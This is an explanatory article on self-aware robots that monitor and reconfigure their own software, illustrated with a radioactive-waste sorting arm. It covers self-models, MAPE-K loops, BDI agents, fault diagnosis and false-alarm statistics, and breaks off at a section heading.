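# Self-aware robots that monitor their own performance and reconfigure their software, and their safety in nuclear and other hazardous places

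## What a self-aware robot is and why nuclear sites want one

Engineers call a robot self-aware when it holds an explicit model of its own components, abilities and goals and uses that model while it works. The term does not imply consciousness. The robot's software compares what each component does with what it should do. When the two differ, the software can reorganise itself, for instance by starting a spare program or cutting out a faulty sensor. Such robots are most attractive where people cannot go in to make repairs, and nuclear sites are the clearest example.

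A robot arm might sort the contents of an old waste drum inside a sealed cell that nobody may enter. It uses a camera above the table to locate each piece, then lifts the piece and drops it into the bin for its level of radioactivity. Gamma radiation degrades the images from ordinary robot cameras, as Khanam, Aslam and colleagues describe in *Gamma-Induced Image Degradation Analysis of Robot Vision Sensor for Autonomous Inspection*. After some months in this example, the images could be so degraded that the program locating the objects is off by a centimetre or two, and the gripper starts to miss them.

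Today the arm would stop, or an operator would stop it and try to finish the job by remote control using the remaining views. If that failed, a team might have to remove the contaminated arm and replace the camera. A self-aware robot could determine from its model that the location program needs sharper images than the camera now delivers, that the lamps are fine, and that a second camera on the arm's wrist can also supply positions if the arm pauses over each piece. It would then switch to the wrist camera, sort more slowly and report the change. Engineers call this degraded operation, which means continuing to work at reduced performance after a part has failed. Without a second camera, the robot would still stop, but it would at least give the operator a diagnosis.

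Britain's Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, the public body that cleans up the country's old nuclear sites, has committed up to £9.5 million over four years to Auto-SAS, a system meant to sort radioactive waste remotely and autonomously, according to the authority's *NDA launches pioneering robotics partnership to manage nuclear waste* (2025). Part of the motive is cost. Sorting by hand is so hazardous that sites now put mixed waste into the higher, more expensive categories without sorting it, as The Engineer's *Nuclear Decommissioning Authority to invest £9.5m in autonomous radioactive waste sorting project* explains. Whether a sorting robot can also monitor its own performance and reconfigure its software is a separate question.

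### Where the idea comes from

*Self-awareness in mobile robots* (Lim, 1992) anticipated much of the later field. It defined self-awareness as a robot's ability to detect operational abnormalities and deal with them on its own. Lim was building this ability into a robot named SmartyCat at several levels. If a hardware failure disabled one behaviour, the robot would substitute another that served the same function. If the failure was serious, it would abandon its task and take on a new one to correct the problem.

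IBM developed a similar idea for data centres. Computer networks were growing faster than the supply of people able to run them, so in 2001 the company began a programme called autonomic computing, named after the part of the nervous system that regulates heartbeat and breathing without conscious effort. IBM wanted systems that would configure, repair, optimise and protect themselves. One requirement was that such a system have knowledge of its own resources, capabilities, limits and connections to other systems.

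Dennis and Fisher (2020), in *Verifiable Self-Aware Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, added the requirement that people should be able to check the system's decisions, which matters much more for a robot among radioactive waste than for a web server. Their design places the key decisions in a rational agent, a program that works from explicit beliefs, goals and plans. Because the agent represents its intentions in readable symbols, engineers can see why it chose an action. They can also use formal verification to prove mathematically what it will and will not do.

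In *Robot know thyself* (Robohub, 2012), the roboticist Alan Winfield proposed that a minimally self-aware system monitors some internal property and reacts appropriately when that property changes. A robot that monitors its battery and recharges when the charge is low meets this definition. Winfield ranked a robot with an internal model of itself higher, because it can try out actions in simulation and pick the safest.

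The battery rule would be of little use to the waste-sorting arm. A low battery is one symptom with one remedy, but a bad picture may come from the camera, the lamp, a dirty lens or a loose cable, and each needs a different remedy. To tell these causes apart, the software needs a description of which parts feed which others and how each behaves when it is working properly. This is why the definition at the start of this section requires an explicit model.

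### Who or what makes the decision

Automatic, adaptive and autonomous systems differ in where their decisions come from, though people often use the three words interchangeably. An automatic system follows decisions its designer made in advance. An automatic sorting arm, for example, runs through a fixed sequence and halts if image quality drops below a set threshold. An adaptive system adjusts its response to feedback from its surroundings, using a formula the designer chose. Its camera software might lengthen the exposure as the picture darkens. An autonomous system chooses for itself among options that may have quite different consequences. It could change cameras, continue sorting only the large pieces, or stop and call for help.

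Self-awareness and autonomy are separate properties, although they often occur together. A robot could precisely diagnose a fault in its own camera and still leave a person to choose the remedy. A cautious nuclear operator may well prefer this to a robot that chooses its own remedy, at least at first.

### The software that works and the software that watches

Designers usually split the robot's software into two parts. The managed system does the robot's job, which for the sorting arm means finding objects, planning movements and driving the gripper. The managing system monitors the managed system and changes it when necessary. *Software Engineering for Self-Adaptive Robotics* (Sartaj, Esterle and colleagues, 2025) calls these parts the control software and the autonomic manager. Because the repair logic is separate from the sorting code, engineers can examine either one on its own.

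The managing system can change the managed system only if the managed system is made of parts that can be swapped. Many robots get such parts by using ROS, the Robot Operating System, which is widely used software that links separate programs, called nodes, by messages. A node publishes messages on a named channel, called a topic, and any other node can subscribe to that topic. In the sorting arm, the driver of the overhead camera is a node that publishes images. The location program subscribes to the images and publishes the positions of objects, which the movement planner subscribes to.

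In ROS, a node subscribes to a topic and not to a particular sender, which makes it easy to swap one sender for another. If the wrist camera's driver starts publishing on the image topic, the location program keeps receiving images with no change to its code. But it will compute wrong positions unless it is notified that the images now come from a moving viewpoint a few centimetres above the waste.

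A managing system typically runs the MAPE-K loop, which comes from IBM's programme and stands for Monitor, Analyse, Plan and Execute over shared Knowledge. In the failing camera example, the Monitor step gathers data such as image sharpness, image rate and the share of grasps that succeed. The Analyse step compares these with expected values. Grasps are failing and sharpness has dropped, but the gripper's own readings are normal, so the fault is probably in the camera. The Plan step produces a new configuration, meaning a choice of running components with their settings and connections. Here, the new configuration has the overhead driver off, the wrist driver on, positions corrected for the new viewpoint and the arm speed reduced. The Execute step stops, starts and reconnects the nodes. Knowledge is the store that all the steps use, and it holds the robot's model of itself and a record of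 past changes and their results. A recent extension, MAPLE-K, adds a Legitimate step before Execute to check that the plan is safe.

MAPE-K organises the work into a cycle, but it doesn't provide methods for the hard steps, such as diagnosis. Reconfiguration here means changing the robot's software. Modular robots, whose units detach and rejoin to change the machine's physical shape, are a separate line of research.

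### What is special about nuclear sites

Radiation keeps people out of some parts of nuclear sites. Dose rates can reach many sieverts an hour at accident scenes and where sites hold spent fuel or reprocessed material, according to *Towards Robotically Supported Decommissioning of Nuclear Sites* (2017). The sievert measures radiation dose by its harm to people, and the American limit for a radiation worker is 0.05 sievert a year. At one sievert an hour, a worker would reach that limit in three minutes.

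Early record-keeping was loose by modern standards, and Marturi, Rastegarpanah and colleagues (2017) report in *Towards Advanced Robotic Manipulations for Nuclear Decommissioning* that many containers of old nuclear waste have unknown or mixed contents. At Sellafield, Britain's largest nuclear site, 69,600 cubic metres of old intermediate-level waste have to go into 179,000 storage containers, and many of the old containers must first be cut open and their contents sorted. Engineers therefore cannot specify the whole task in advance. A project at Sellafield is also putting a robot arm into gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which operators handle radioactive material through thick gloves. There too, according to Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin (2026) in *Designing for Error Recovery in Human-Robot Interaction*, a canister's contents and contamination are unknown until someone empties it into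 the glovebox.

The work is also long-term, since stores for the more active waste may need inspection for over a century. Electronics in a radiation field last far less time than that. The total dose a component accumulates is the relevant measure for this slow damage. *A Framework for Semantics-based Situational Awareness during Mobile Robot Deployments* (2025) distinguishes it from the dose rate at a given moment. Engineers usually state total dose in grays. One gray is a joule of absorbed energy per kilogram, and for gamma rays it is roughly equivalent to a sievert.

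Radiation tolerance varies widely with the type of equipment. The figures below come from *Radiation tolerance of a small COTS single board computer for mobile robots* (West, Knapp and colleagues, 2022), the trade publication NS Energy, and the camera maker Mirion's own ratings.

| Equipment | Total dose tolerated | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processors and microcontrollers | about 100 grays | West and colleagues |
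| Radiation-hardened processors | 1,000 to 10,000 grays | West and colleagues |
| Camera for use inside reactor containment | about 10,000 grays | NS Energy |
| Specialist radiation-tolerant cameras | 1 to 2 million grays | Mirion |

The four-legged robot Spot has withstood 413 rem of gamma radiation without a system failure, which *Physics-Guided Robotic Radiation Source Localization along Arbitrary Measurement Paths in Unstructured Environments* (2026) equates to 82 years of a worker's annual limit. But 413 rem is only about four grays. The test shows that Spot can go where a person cannot, but gives little indication of whether it could work for a year beside highly active waste.

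To find the dose at which a robot's computer fails, West and colleagues ran ROS on five small commercial computers, of a make already used in nuclear robots, and exposed them to a cobalt-60 source until they stopped working. The boards failed at between 103 and 117 grays, and the average was 111. The team assumed that a robot would spend five hours a day on inspections at a tenth of a gray an hour, which adds up to 125 grays in a working year. At that rate, an unshielded board would last about 44 weeks, or about 30 with the team's safety margin.

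A tungsten shielding box of one to two kilograms would extend the board's life to the full year, but protecting it to a dose of 10,000 grays would take 17.4 kilograms of shielding, nearly the whole payload of a common mobile robot. Hardened processors cost around a thousand times as much as consumer ones, and the British nuclear industry has said that it prefers cheap, expendable parts. That preference is sensible, but it means that a robot's parts will routinely fail in service.

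When the boards failed, the current dropped suddenly, with no intermittent faults beforehand, and every ROS message stopped at the same moment. A managing system on the same board would have failed too, so some of the monitoring must run on other hardware, and it cannot simply wait for symptoms. West and colleagues traced the fault to the circuitry that regulates the board's voltage. They suggest monitoring that voltage and withdrawing the robot once the voltage passes a set limit, while the robot can still drive itself out.

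A robot that does not get out of a nuclear site creates new problems. Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin note that ruined equipment adds to the radioactive waste. *Robot-Assisted Nuclear Disaster Response* (2022) warns that a robot stuck at an accident site may also block the way for whatever is sent in next.

### Why remote control is not enough

One alternative is to leave all the judgement to a person outside the cell. Nuclear sites mostly do this already through teleoperation, in which an operator controls each of the robot's movements from a distance. Marturi and colleagues describe an operator at Sellafield who looks through more than a metre of lead glass, with poor depth perception, and pushes buttons to move each joint of a hydraulic arm. The arm has no joint sensors, so a computer cannot work out which joints to turn to bring the gripper to a given point, and the operator does it from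 experience. The lack of sensors also leaves the arm with very little information from which to build any awareness of itself. Adding sensors is difficult because radiation damages them and new parts would compromise the machine's long-standing certification.

*Assessing tele-manipulation systems using task performance for glovebox operations* (Lopez Pulgarin, Tokatli and colleagues, 2022) compared teleoperation with working by hand. Seven people, six of them trained remote-handling operators, searched a small area inside a glovebox for simulated contamination, first with a gloved hand and then through a robot arm with force feedback. Searches by hand took 96 seconds on average and missed nothing. Searches through the robot took 199 seconds on average and missed 0.42 contaminated squares per trial, and participants knocked the probe against the floor significantly more often. They reported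 high effort and did not improve steadily with repetition. The sample was small, and the study tested only one commercial system. However, participants stood half a metre from the glovebox and had a much clearer view of the work than a camera feed from a sealed cell would provide.

Handing part of the job to software speeds it up. In a laboratory test by Marturi and colleagues, ten novices stacked three blocks by remote control with a success rate of 0.74, and many had trouble matching one camera view to another. When a person only picked out the block and vision software guided the arm, stacking took 49 seconds on average, which was faster than the novices. Two of the ten runs with the software failed because it lost track of the object.

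Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin argue that robots should do more to recover from errors of this sort. They calculate that if a task fails 5% of the time and recovery also fails 5% of the time, the overall failure rate falls to 0.25%. That figure is right only if the two failures are independent, and they are not when a failing camera causes both. An arm that misses its grasp because the picture is wrong will miss again on the second try unless something has first identified the camera as the cause.

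## The robot's model of itself: components, abilities and expected behaviour

A self-model is a robot's stored description of its own components and their expected behaviour. Engineers can write it by hand or let the robot learn it from its own movements. So far, handwritten self-models have mostly described the software and what it can do, while learned ones have mostly described the shape of the robot's body.

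### What the self-model has to contain

A robot's model of itself needs more than a list of parts. *A General Architecture for Flexible Autonomous Systems*, by Dennis, Cucco and Fisher, states that an agent about to replace a component must know what the current and new components offer, what the new one requires, and how it interacts with the rest of the system.

Sijs, Hernandez-Corbato and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can I do it?* that knowledge about a robot's components and abilities usually sits in engineering reports, where the robot cannot use it. They put this knowledge into a database that the robot can query while it works. In their worked example, a camera needs 5 watts of power at 5 volts and a minimum amount of visible light, and it delivers 30 images a second on a named ROS topic. Its record has a field for image quality, which stays empty until something measures it, and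 a health flag. The flag starts as "false" because the software must check that the camera's requirements are met before treating the camera as working.

Another record describes a program that detects objects in the images. The program needs only an image to list the objects in it, but also needs the robot's position and orientation to locate them in the room. Logical rules then match what one component provides to what another needs, and chain the matches into complete configurations.

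This would prevent the mistake the sorting arm could have made when it switched to its wrist camera. If the self-model records that locating an object requires both an image and the camera's current pose, the software will treat a configuration without the arm's joint readings as incomplete and will not offer it.

The model must also include an estimate of how well each configuration performs, so that the robot can compare it with what the task needs. Sijs and colleagues gave a Spot robot three ways to search a room for people: walking around with the camera, looking around from one place, and calling out and listening for a reply. For the camera, the expected error in a person's position is 0.25 metres plus the square root of the distance in metres, a formula the team describes as a heuristic. For listening, it is half the room's diagonal. In a room of three metres by four, the expected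 error is therefore 2.5 metres for listening and 2.25 metres for the camera at a distance of four metres, so the robot loses little accuracy by listening if a room of this size is dark.

### Beliefs, goals and plans

In Dennis and Fisher's design, the program that uses the self-model is a rational agent. Most such agents follow the belief-desire-intention (BDI) scheme. A belief is a statement the agent currently stores as true, such as "the gripper is at the bin". A desire is a long-term goal, and an intention is a goal the agent is actively pursuing. Engineers write a library of plans in advance, and the agent selects the plan that fits its beliefs and goals. The agent does not invent plans itself, but it can call on a separate planning program.

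Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues, in *Adaptive Cognitive Agents*, give this plan for a robot that patrols between numbered waypoints, written in the agent language Gwendolen:

`+!at(1) : {B at(0)} <- move(0, 1), +!at(2)`

When the robot acquires the goal of being at waypoint 1 and believes it is at waypoint 0, it moves to waypoint 1 and then adopts the goal of being at waypoint 2. Three similar plans complete the circuit. A model checker can search the program's possible runs for violations of a safety rule.

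The plan relies on the unstated assumption that `move(0, 1)` ends at waypoint 1. Some agent languages make this problem worse by adding an action's expected result to the robot's beliefs as soon as the action ends, without checking a sensor. A sorting robot programmed this way would believe that a piece of waste was in the bin even if it was lying on the floor.

Dennis and Fisher make the assumption explicit by describing each capability with six items: an identifier, a precondition, a postcondition, and the conditions under which the action has succeeded, has failed or must be aborted. For the sorting arm, a movement from X to Y might have this description:

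| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Identifier | move(X, Y) |
| Precondition | The gripper is at X |
| Postcondition | The gripper is at Y and no longer at X |
| Success | The joint sensors place the gripper within 5 millimetres of Y |
| Failure | The arm has stopped elsewhere, or ten seconds have passed |
| Abort | The force sensor registers a collision |

The last three items matter because physical actions take time. *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* (Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues, 2020) explains that most BDI languages either suspend the agent until an action finishes or leave the programmer to track its progress. With explicit conditions for success, failure and abort, the agent can do other work while it monitors the action.

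### Why a sound replacement may still be a bad one

In Dennis and Fisher's example, `move(X, Y)` begins to miss its target. The self-model also contains `feedback(Y)`, which approaches Y by using sensor readings to correct the movement. The agent can replace `move(X, Y)` with `feedback(Y)`.

The argument for the replacement is short. `move(X, Y)` requires that the robot be at X and promises that it will end at Y. Suppose that `feedback(Y)` makes the same promise and requires nothing that does not already hold at X. Then it can start wherever `move(X, Y)` could have started, and any later step that needs the robot to be at Y can go ahead. In symbols, the replacement is sound if

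Pre(move) ⇒ Pre(feedback) and Post(feedback) ⇒ Post(move).

*Plan Library Reconfigurability in BDI Agents* (Cardoso, Dennis and Fisher, 2019) applies the test to the whole plan instead of the single step. A replacement is acceptable if the altered plan still achieves the original plan's postconditions whenever the original preconditions hold. This allows more freedom, so a Mars rover that plans to transmit data about a rock sample may transmit from a different place, because the plan's purpose does not include where the rover ends up.

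*Adaptive Cognitive Agents* also describes a replacement that achieves everything the old action did but has an additional effect that makes a later action in the plan impossible. For example, if `feedback(Y)` left the wrist camera folded down in front of the gripper, the arm would arrive at Y and be unable to grasp anything. The two implications above do not rule this out, so the agent also has to check the steps that follow.

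Even a replacement that passes all these tests may be too slow or too imprecise. If `move` took two seconds and landed within a millimetre, while `feedback` takes twenty seconds and lands within five millimetres, both make "the gripper is at Y" true. But `feedback` may be fine for a length of pipe and useless for a small bolt. The proof is correct, but it covers only the conditions the engineer wrote. One remedy, proposed by Stringer and colleagues in 2020, is to add time and energy limits to the postconditions, so that a rover that arrives but takes too long counts as failing. The robot can then record the action again under a new limit, and the planner can decide whether the slower version is acceptable.

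### Turning sensor readings into statements

The joint sensors produce a stream of numbers, but the agent reasons only with discrete statements such as "the gripper is at Y". Dennis and colleagues therefore place a program called an abstraction engine between the sensors and the agent. It converts measured distances into statements such as `toofar` or `tooclose`, and passes on only what the agent needs. It also turns the agent's decisions into commands for the control software.

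These statements go into a knowledge base with three parts. The perception part holds statements about the outside world, derived from sensors and diagnostic programs. The configuration part describes the existing components and their capabilities, so it contains most of the self-model. The program data part holds maps, route plans, models and measurements that several components share. The agent subscribes to particular facts and is notified when one of them changes. It can look up the rest when needed, so it isn't overloaded with updates.

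Dennis and colleagues use the example of a robot whose main camera has become noisy to show how the parts work together. Two other cameras are each less precise but reasonably accurate as a pair, so the agent switches them on and takes the visual data from them. It must then update the description of the visual component to show the lower accuracy, and check whether that accuracy is sufficient for its plans and goals. If it didn't update the description, it would keep making plans based on the main camera, which it had switched off.

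The abstraction engine is a weak point, though, because it discards information. Suppose it reports the overhead camera's picture as `sharp` until sharpness falls below 60% of its original value. As gamma radiation slowly degrades the camera, the agent's belief is the same at 95%, 80% and 61%, so the agent cannot prepare for the decline. Engineers could add statements such as `gettingworse` to describe the decline, but they have to think of them beforehand, and each one makes the agent's program larger and harder to check.

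### Which actions remain possible

*ROSA* (Rezende Silva, Päßler and colleagues, 2025) describes a managing system for robots that run on ROS 2. The name is short for robot self-adaptation. The system's knowledge model centres on the link between each capability and the software it depends on, which a list of capabilities alone does not show. The researchers tested the model on a simulated underwater vehicle that searches for a pipeline and inspects it.

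An action in this model requires certain functions. Searching for the pipeline, for example, requires functions that generate a search path and maintain the vehicle's motion. Each function has one or more designs, which are sets of components that can provide it. A program that traces a spiral could generate the search path, and so could one that goes back and forth as if mowing a lawn. Each component can have several groups of settings. The spiral program has three, for high, medium and low search altitudes.

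Engineers attach constraints at any of these levels. The high altitude has first priority, but the vehicle may use it only while measured water visibility is above 3.25. When the water becomes murkier, a rule marks that altitude as unfeasible and the software switches to a lower one. Searching and inspecting each require a battery charge of at least 25%. If the charge drops to 20%, the rules mark both actions as unfeasible, and a query for possible actions returns only recharging. To add this behaviour, the team entered one new action in the knowledge model and a constraint on each of the two existing actions. In simulation, the vehicle coped with failed thrusters, murky water and a low battery.

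Rezende Silva and colleagues also modelled a wheeled robot from earlier research, which has three sensors and three programs for working out its own position. Only five of the nine possible pairs of program and sensor work, because two of the programs need either the laser scanner or the depth sensor, and the third needs the camera. In poor light, the camera also needs a lamp. An engineer could remember this for one robot with three sensors. With dozens of components, each with its own conditions, looking up which combinations work in a database is far more reliable than relying on memory.

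ROSA's model can include some of the information that preconditions and postconditions leave out. Engineers can record an estimate of how a configuration will affect a measured quantity, such as energy use or safety, and specify which quantity matters most for an action. But the planner in the published software does not use these estimates. It selects the feasible configuration with the highest priority, as set by an engineer before the mission. If that configuration has become slow through wear but still meets its constraints, the planner will keep selecting it.

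### Self-models that robots learn

All these models depend on an engineer who knows how the robot is built. Bongard, Zykov and Lipson (2006), in *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling*, built a four-legged robot that worked out its own shape. The software had a list of the robot's parts, including eight motorised joints, but no information about how they fitted together.

The robot began with a random movement and recorded two angles that showed how far its body had tilted. The software then generated a set of competing self-models, each a simulated body that might have produced those angles. The Future of Things' *Self Modeling Robot* describes how the software next looked for the movement on which the candidates' predictions differed most, which the robot then carried out. The software discarded candidates that predicted the tilt badly and varied the better ones in a process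 based on natural selection. After 16 such movements, it used the best model to develop a gait in simulation, which the robot then tried on the floor. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the self-model changed to fit the new readings, and the robot found a different gait.

The robot tests only movements for which the candidate models predict different tilts, since a movement for which they all predict the same tilt would not help it choose between them. It therefore needs few physical trials, which is valuable when each one could damage the robot or its surroundings.

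Later robots learned their shape from video. Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2022), in *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*, surrounded a robot arm with five cameras and let it move at random for about three hours. From the recordings, a neural network learned to predict whether the robot's body would occupy a given point in space when its joints were at given angles. The predictions were accurate to about 1% of the workspace, which is good enough to plan movements around obstacles. A mismatch between the predicted and observed body can also reveal and locate damage. Hu, Lin and Lipson (2025), in *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, needed only a short video from a single ordinary camera.

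These methods would suit the sorting arm if a collision bent one of its links. They would not help much when the overhead camera fails, because the arm's shape is unchanged and the learned model contains no entry for the location program or the topic it subscribes to. They also depend on working cameras, which the arm no longer has.

An experiment by Lipson and Juan Zagal came closer to a learned model of software. They gave one robot two controllers, according to Scientific American's *Automaton, Know Thyself*. The first learned to chase blue dots of light and avoid red ones, while the second learned a model of how the first behaved and whether it succeeded. The researchers then reversed the rewards. The second controller altered the incoming data so that red dots appeared blue and blue dots red, rather than retraining the first controller. The robot adapted after four to ten physical experiments,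 where traditional evolutionary methods would have taken thousands. But the software was very small and had a single job. Bongard told the magazine that robots in this research had perhaps eight to a dozen moving parts, and that it was an open question whether the approach would still produce good self-models in larger machines.

Learned models are also hard to verify, which is an obstacle at a nuclear site. An engineer can read and dispute a capability description, but not the weights of a neural network. Stringer and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that nobody could directly verify the learning algorithms they hoped to use. They concluded that where a robot cannot safely learn from failure, a controlled stop may be better than an attempt at recovery. Random exploratory movements over an open drum of waste would seem to be such a case. An operator could let the arm learn its shape in a clean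 workshop before installation, but the model would start to go out of date once the arm entered the cell.

### When the self-model is wrong

Learned self-models can include limbs the robot does not have. Lipson told Scientific American that the four-legged robot sometimes developed such a "phantom limb". This is not surprising, since more than one body shape can fit the two tilt angles used as evidence.

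Handwritten models can also contain simple errors, such as a wrong number. In the worked example by Sijs and colleagues, the camera needs light of at least 500 lumen, but their description of the camera on the Spot robot gives 50. The two figures may refer to different cameras. But if someone entered the wrong one in a robot's knowledge base, no logical rule would detect the error, and the robot might rule out a camera that would work.

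Omissions are harder to find than wrong numbers, because the robot cannot use an ability that nobody listed. In experiments in *Adaptive Cognitive Agents*, a simulated robot patrolled five waypoints, and one of its movements began to end in the wrong place. The robot found a way around the problem in three runs out of ten when each additional route had only a 10% chance of being in the model, and in nine or ten when the chance was 50% or more. Plan libraries leave things out too. *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents* (2026) criticises them as mere collections of plans for separate goals, although the right reaction to an event can depend on which larger goal the agent is pursuing.

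Cardoso and colleagues assume that capability descriptions are complete and correct. That may be true when the robot is installed, but the descriptions will become less accurate each year as the robot wears in a radiation field. The 2020 proposal drops this assumption and lists radiation exposure as one reason an action may deteriorate permanently. Each action starts as functional, becomes suspect when it begins to fail, and is deprecated after repeated failures. If an otherwise reliable action fails once, the robot just tries it again.

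Lewis and Sarkadi (2023), in *Reflective Artificial Intelligence*, object that the architecture from which BDI agents descend cannot learn self-models and integrate them into its reasoning. *Adaptive Cognitive Agents* partly addresses this. Its agent keeps a log of recent actions, with the outcome and changes in belief that followed each one. Suppose the log holds five attempts at `move(0, 1)`. The first succeeded, the next two ended at waypoint 3 because of an obstacle, and the last two left the robot where it was. If the threshold is four failures, the action is now deprecated. The agent weights the failures 1, 2, 3 and 4, from oldest to most recent. "Ends at waypoint 3" scores 3 and "nothing changes" scores 7, so the agent rewrites the action's description to show that it has no effect. A planner then looks for another way to reach waypoint 1.

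The log is kept short so that occasional failures don't add up over months and lead the agent to reject a good action. However, this also makes the agent slow to notice gradual wear. If a gripper drops one piece in ten and the drops are independent, the chance that any given five attempts include four or more failures is about 0.05%. If it drops one piece in two, the chance is still only 19%. A longer log with a lower threshold would catch the decline earlier but cause more false alarms. *Adaptive Cognitive Agents* treats false alarms as a minor problem, because further failures would soon lead the agent to restore the original description. That is reasonable for a patrolling robot in a simulation, but for a robot working over an open waste drum, each of those further failures might be a dropped piece.

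A more serious difficulty is that this agent relies entirely on accurate perception, and the 2020 proposal likewise assumes that every report reaching the self-model is correct. This assumption fails when a sensor is faulty, which is a situation the self-model is supposed to handle. If the sorting arm's overhead camera places every object two centimetres to the left of its true position, the arm moves to the wrong point, closes its gripper on nothing and logs a failed grasp. After enough failed grasps, the agent would rewrite its description of the working gripper and leave its description of the faulty camera unchanged.

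The robot needs evidence from a source other than the camera to notice the real error. Joint sensors can show that the arm went where the software sent it, and force readings can show that the gripper closed normally. Engineers could also fix a mark to the table at a known position and have the robot locate it once an hour. If the mark appears to have moved two centimetres while the arm's readings are normal, the camera's entry in the model is the one to correct.

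## Noticing that something is wrong and finding the cause

The mark on the table is a useful check because the self-model contains the position where the mark should appear. Most monitoring is a comparison of this kind. The software predicts a value, measures the actual value and subtracts one from the other. Engineers call the result the residual:

residual = predicted value − observed value

Sensors are noisy and models are approximate, so the residual is rarely zero even in a healthy robot. The engineer therefore sets a threshold, and the monitor raises an alarm only when the size of the residual exceeds it. Engineers commonly record the residual while the robot is working properly and set the threshold a fixed number of standard deviations above the mean, often three. Suppose the camera usually misplaces the mark by 1 millimetre, with a standard deviation of 0.5 millimetres. The threshold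 is then 2.5 millimetres, and a shift of two centimetres far exceeds it.

A lower threshold would catch smaller faults and catch them sooner, but noise would also cross it more often. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) measures both sides of this trade-off for robots run by neural networks: how often a monitor raises an alarm in runs that succeed, and how long it takes to raise one in runs that fail.

### Components, actions and progress

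The simplest checks test a single component, such as whether the camera still delivers 30 images a second or a motor draws its usual current. A failed check shows which component to examine. But the robot can still drop things when every component passes, for instance because someone refitted the camera at a slight angle.

Other checks concern the outcome of an action. Frasca, Krause and colleagues (2020), in *Can You Do This?*, describe software that tests an action's preconditions, its postconditions and its operating conditions, which must hold throughout the action. For example, a walking robot must remain standing. The robot may have to act to test a condition, such as by turning its camera to see whether its gripper holds anything.

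A robot checking its own actions can easily test the wrong outcome. In *iAm.md*, Guarino, Musumeci and colleagues (2026) generated a written description of a simulated robot. The description distinguishes between completing a command and achieving its intended result. When the gripper's controller reports success, the fingers have moved as commanded. The description lists whether they are holding an object as unknown, because the robot has no sensor that could detect this.

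Progress checks measure how much of the job gets done, for example in pieces sorted per hour, rather than the condition of the robot's components. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) presents a monitor called Sentinel that checks separately for erratic behaviour, in which the robot's intended actions change abruptly from moment to moment, and for stalled progress. A gripper that steadily closes on empty air is not erratic, so only the progress check would catch it. The work also warns that false alarms can add up when detectors are combined.

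### Why most alarms can be false

False alarms matter so much because faults are rare. Suppose a fault occurs in one operation in 1,000, and the monitor catches 95% of faults and raises a false alarm in 1% of sound operations. Over 100,000 operations, the expected numbers are:

| | Operations | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| With a fault | 100 | 95 |
| Without a fault | 99,900 | 999 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,094 |

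Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, about 9%, are real. A robot that reconfigured at every alarm would replace working components about ten times for every real fault. The replacement is usually worse than the original, as with the pair of less precise backup cameras, and every switch takes time and can go wrong. After a few months, the robot might be running entirely on backups even though nothing had broken.

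A more sensitive monitor would hardly help. Even if it caught every fault, still only 9% of its alarms would be real. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise that share to nearly half.

Repeating the check also makes alarms much more reliable, provided the fault persists and the errors are independent. Of the 95 real alarms, about 90 would recur on a second check, compared with about 10 of the 999 false ones. Two alarms in a row are right 90% of the time, and three in a row 99.9% of the time. However, waiting for repeated alarms delays the response and misses some faults, since only 86% of faults would set off all three.

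Repeated checks are hard to make independent. If glare from a steel drum confuses the camera once, it will probably do so again a second later, so three alarms are little better evidence than one. A second check with a different sensor, or at least under different lighting, is better. Repeating the check must also be harmless, and trying three times to lift a leaking canister may not be.

### Working out which part has failed

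When an action fails, the alarm does not show which component caused the failure. Dennis and colleagues give the example of a robot that recognises an object and reaches for it but fails to grasp it. The arm may not have reached the right position, the gripper may not have closed on the object, the recognition software may have misidentified the object, or the camera may have recorded the wrong position. They call finding the cause "quite difficult" and do not give a method. They assume that after several failures the agent checks some values, finds noise in the camera and identifies the vision system as the cause.

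Model-based diagnosis, which computer scientists developed in the 1980s, is one way to find the cause of a fault. A diagnosis program uses a description of how each component behaves when healthy to predict what the robot should observe if all of them are healthy. If the robot observes something else, at least one of the components used in that prediction must be faulty, and that group of components is called a conflict. A diagnosis is a set of faulty components that includes at least one member of every conflict, and the program searches for the smallest such sets. NASA's Remote Agent software, which controlled a spacecraft in 1999, included a program of this kind.

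For the failed grasp, the conflict is {arm, gripper, recognition software, camera}, and a fault in any one of the four would explain the failure. If the robot then tries to pick up a test block from a holder at a fixed, stored position, without using the camera, and fails again, that adds the conflict {arm, gripper}. A faulty arm or gripper would explain both failures, but a faulty camera alone would not.

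The preference for small sets comes from probability. Suppose the chance of a fault is 1 in 1,000 for the arm, 2 in 1,000 for the gripper, 3 in 1,000 for the software and 4 in 1,000 for the camera. If faults are independent, the chance that both the arm and the camera are faulty is 4 in a million, a thousand times lower than for the camera alone, so the program can set double faults aside for now. If each fault is equally likely to spoil the grasp, the probabilities after the failure are 10% for the arm, 20% for the gripper, 30% for the software and 40% for the camera.

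Suppose this time that the robot picks up the test block successfully. Faults can be intermittent, so assume that a faulty arm or gripper would still pass this test one time in ten. A fault in the vision system would have no effect on it. Multiplying each probability by the chance of passing, and rescaling so that they add up to 100%, gives:

| Faulty component | After the failed grasp | After the successful test |
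|---|---|---|
| Arm | 10% | 1% |
| Gripper | 20% | 3% |
| Recognition software | 30% | 41% |
| Camera | 40% | 55% |

The test has almost ruled out the arm and gripper as the cause. But the odds of a software fault against a camera fault are still three to four, and repeating the test would not change them because it uses neither component. Checking the mark on the table would not show which of the two is at fault either, since its image passes through both the camera and the software.

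To tell a camera fault from a fault in the recognition software, the robot needs a test that involves only one of them. It could run the software on a stored picture in which every object's position is known. If faulty software would get the answer right only one time in twenty, a right answer raises the probability that the camera is at fault to about 90%. A robot with no stored picture could not tell which was faulty, but this may not matter if the available spare configuration replaces both.

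Radiation weakens the argument for preferring the smallest set of faults that explains a problem, because it damages neighbouring parts at the same time. The five computers that West and colleagues irradiated failed within 14 grays of one another. After a year in the cell, it may be quite likely that two parts have failed, and a program that stops at the smallest explanation may replace one and leave the other in service.

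### Robots that estimate their own chances

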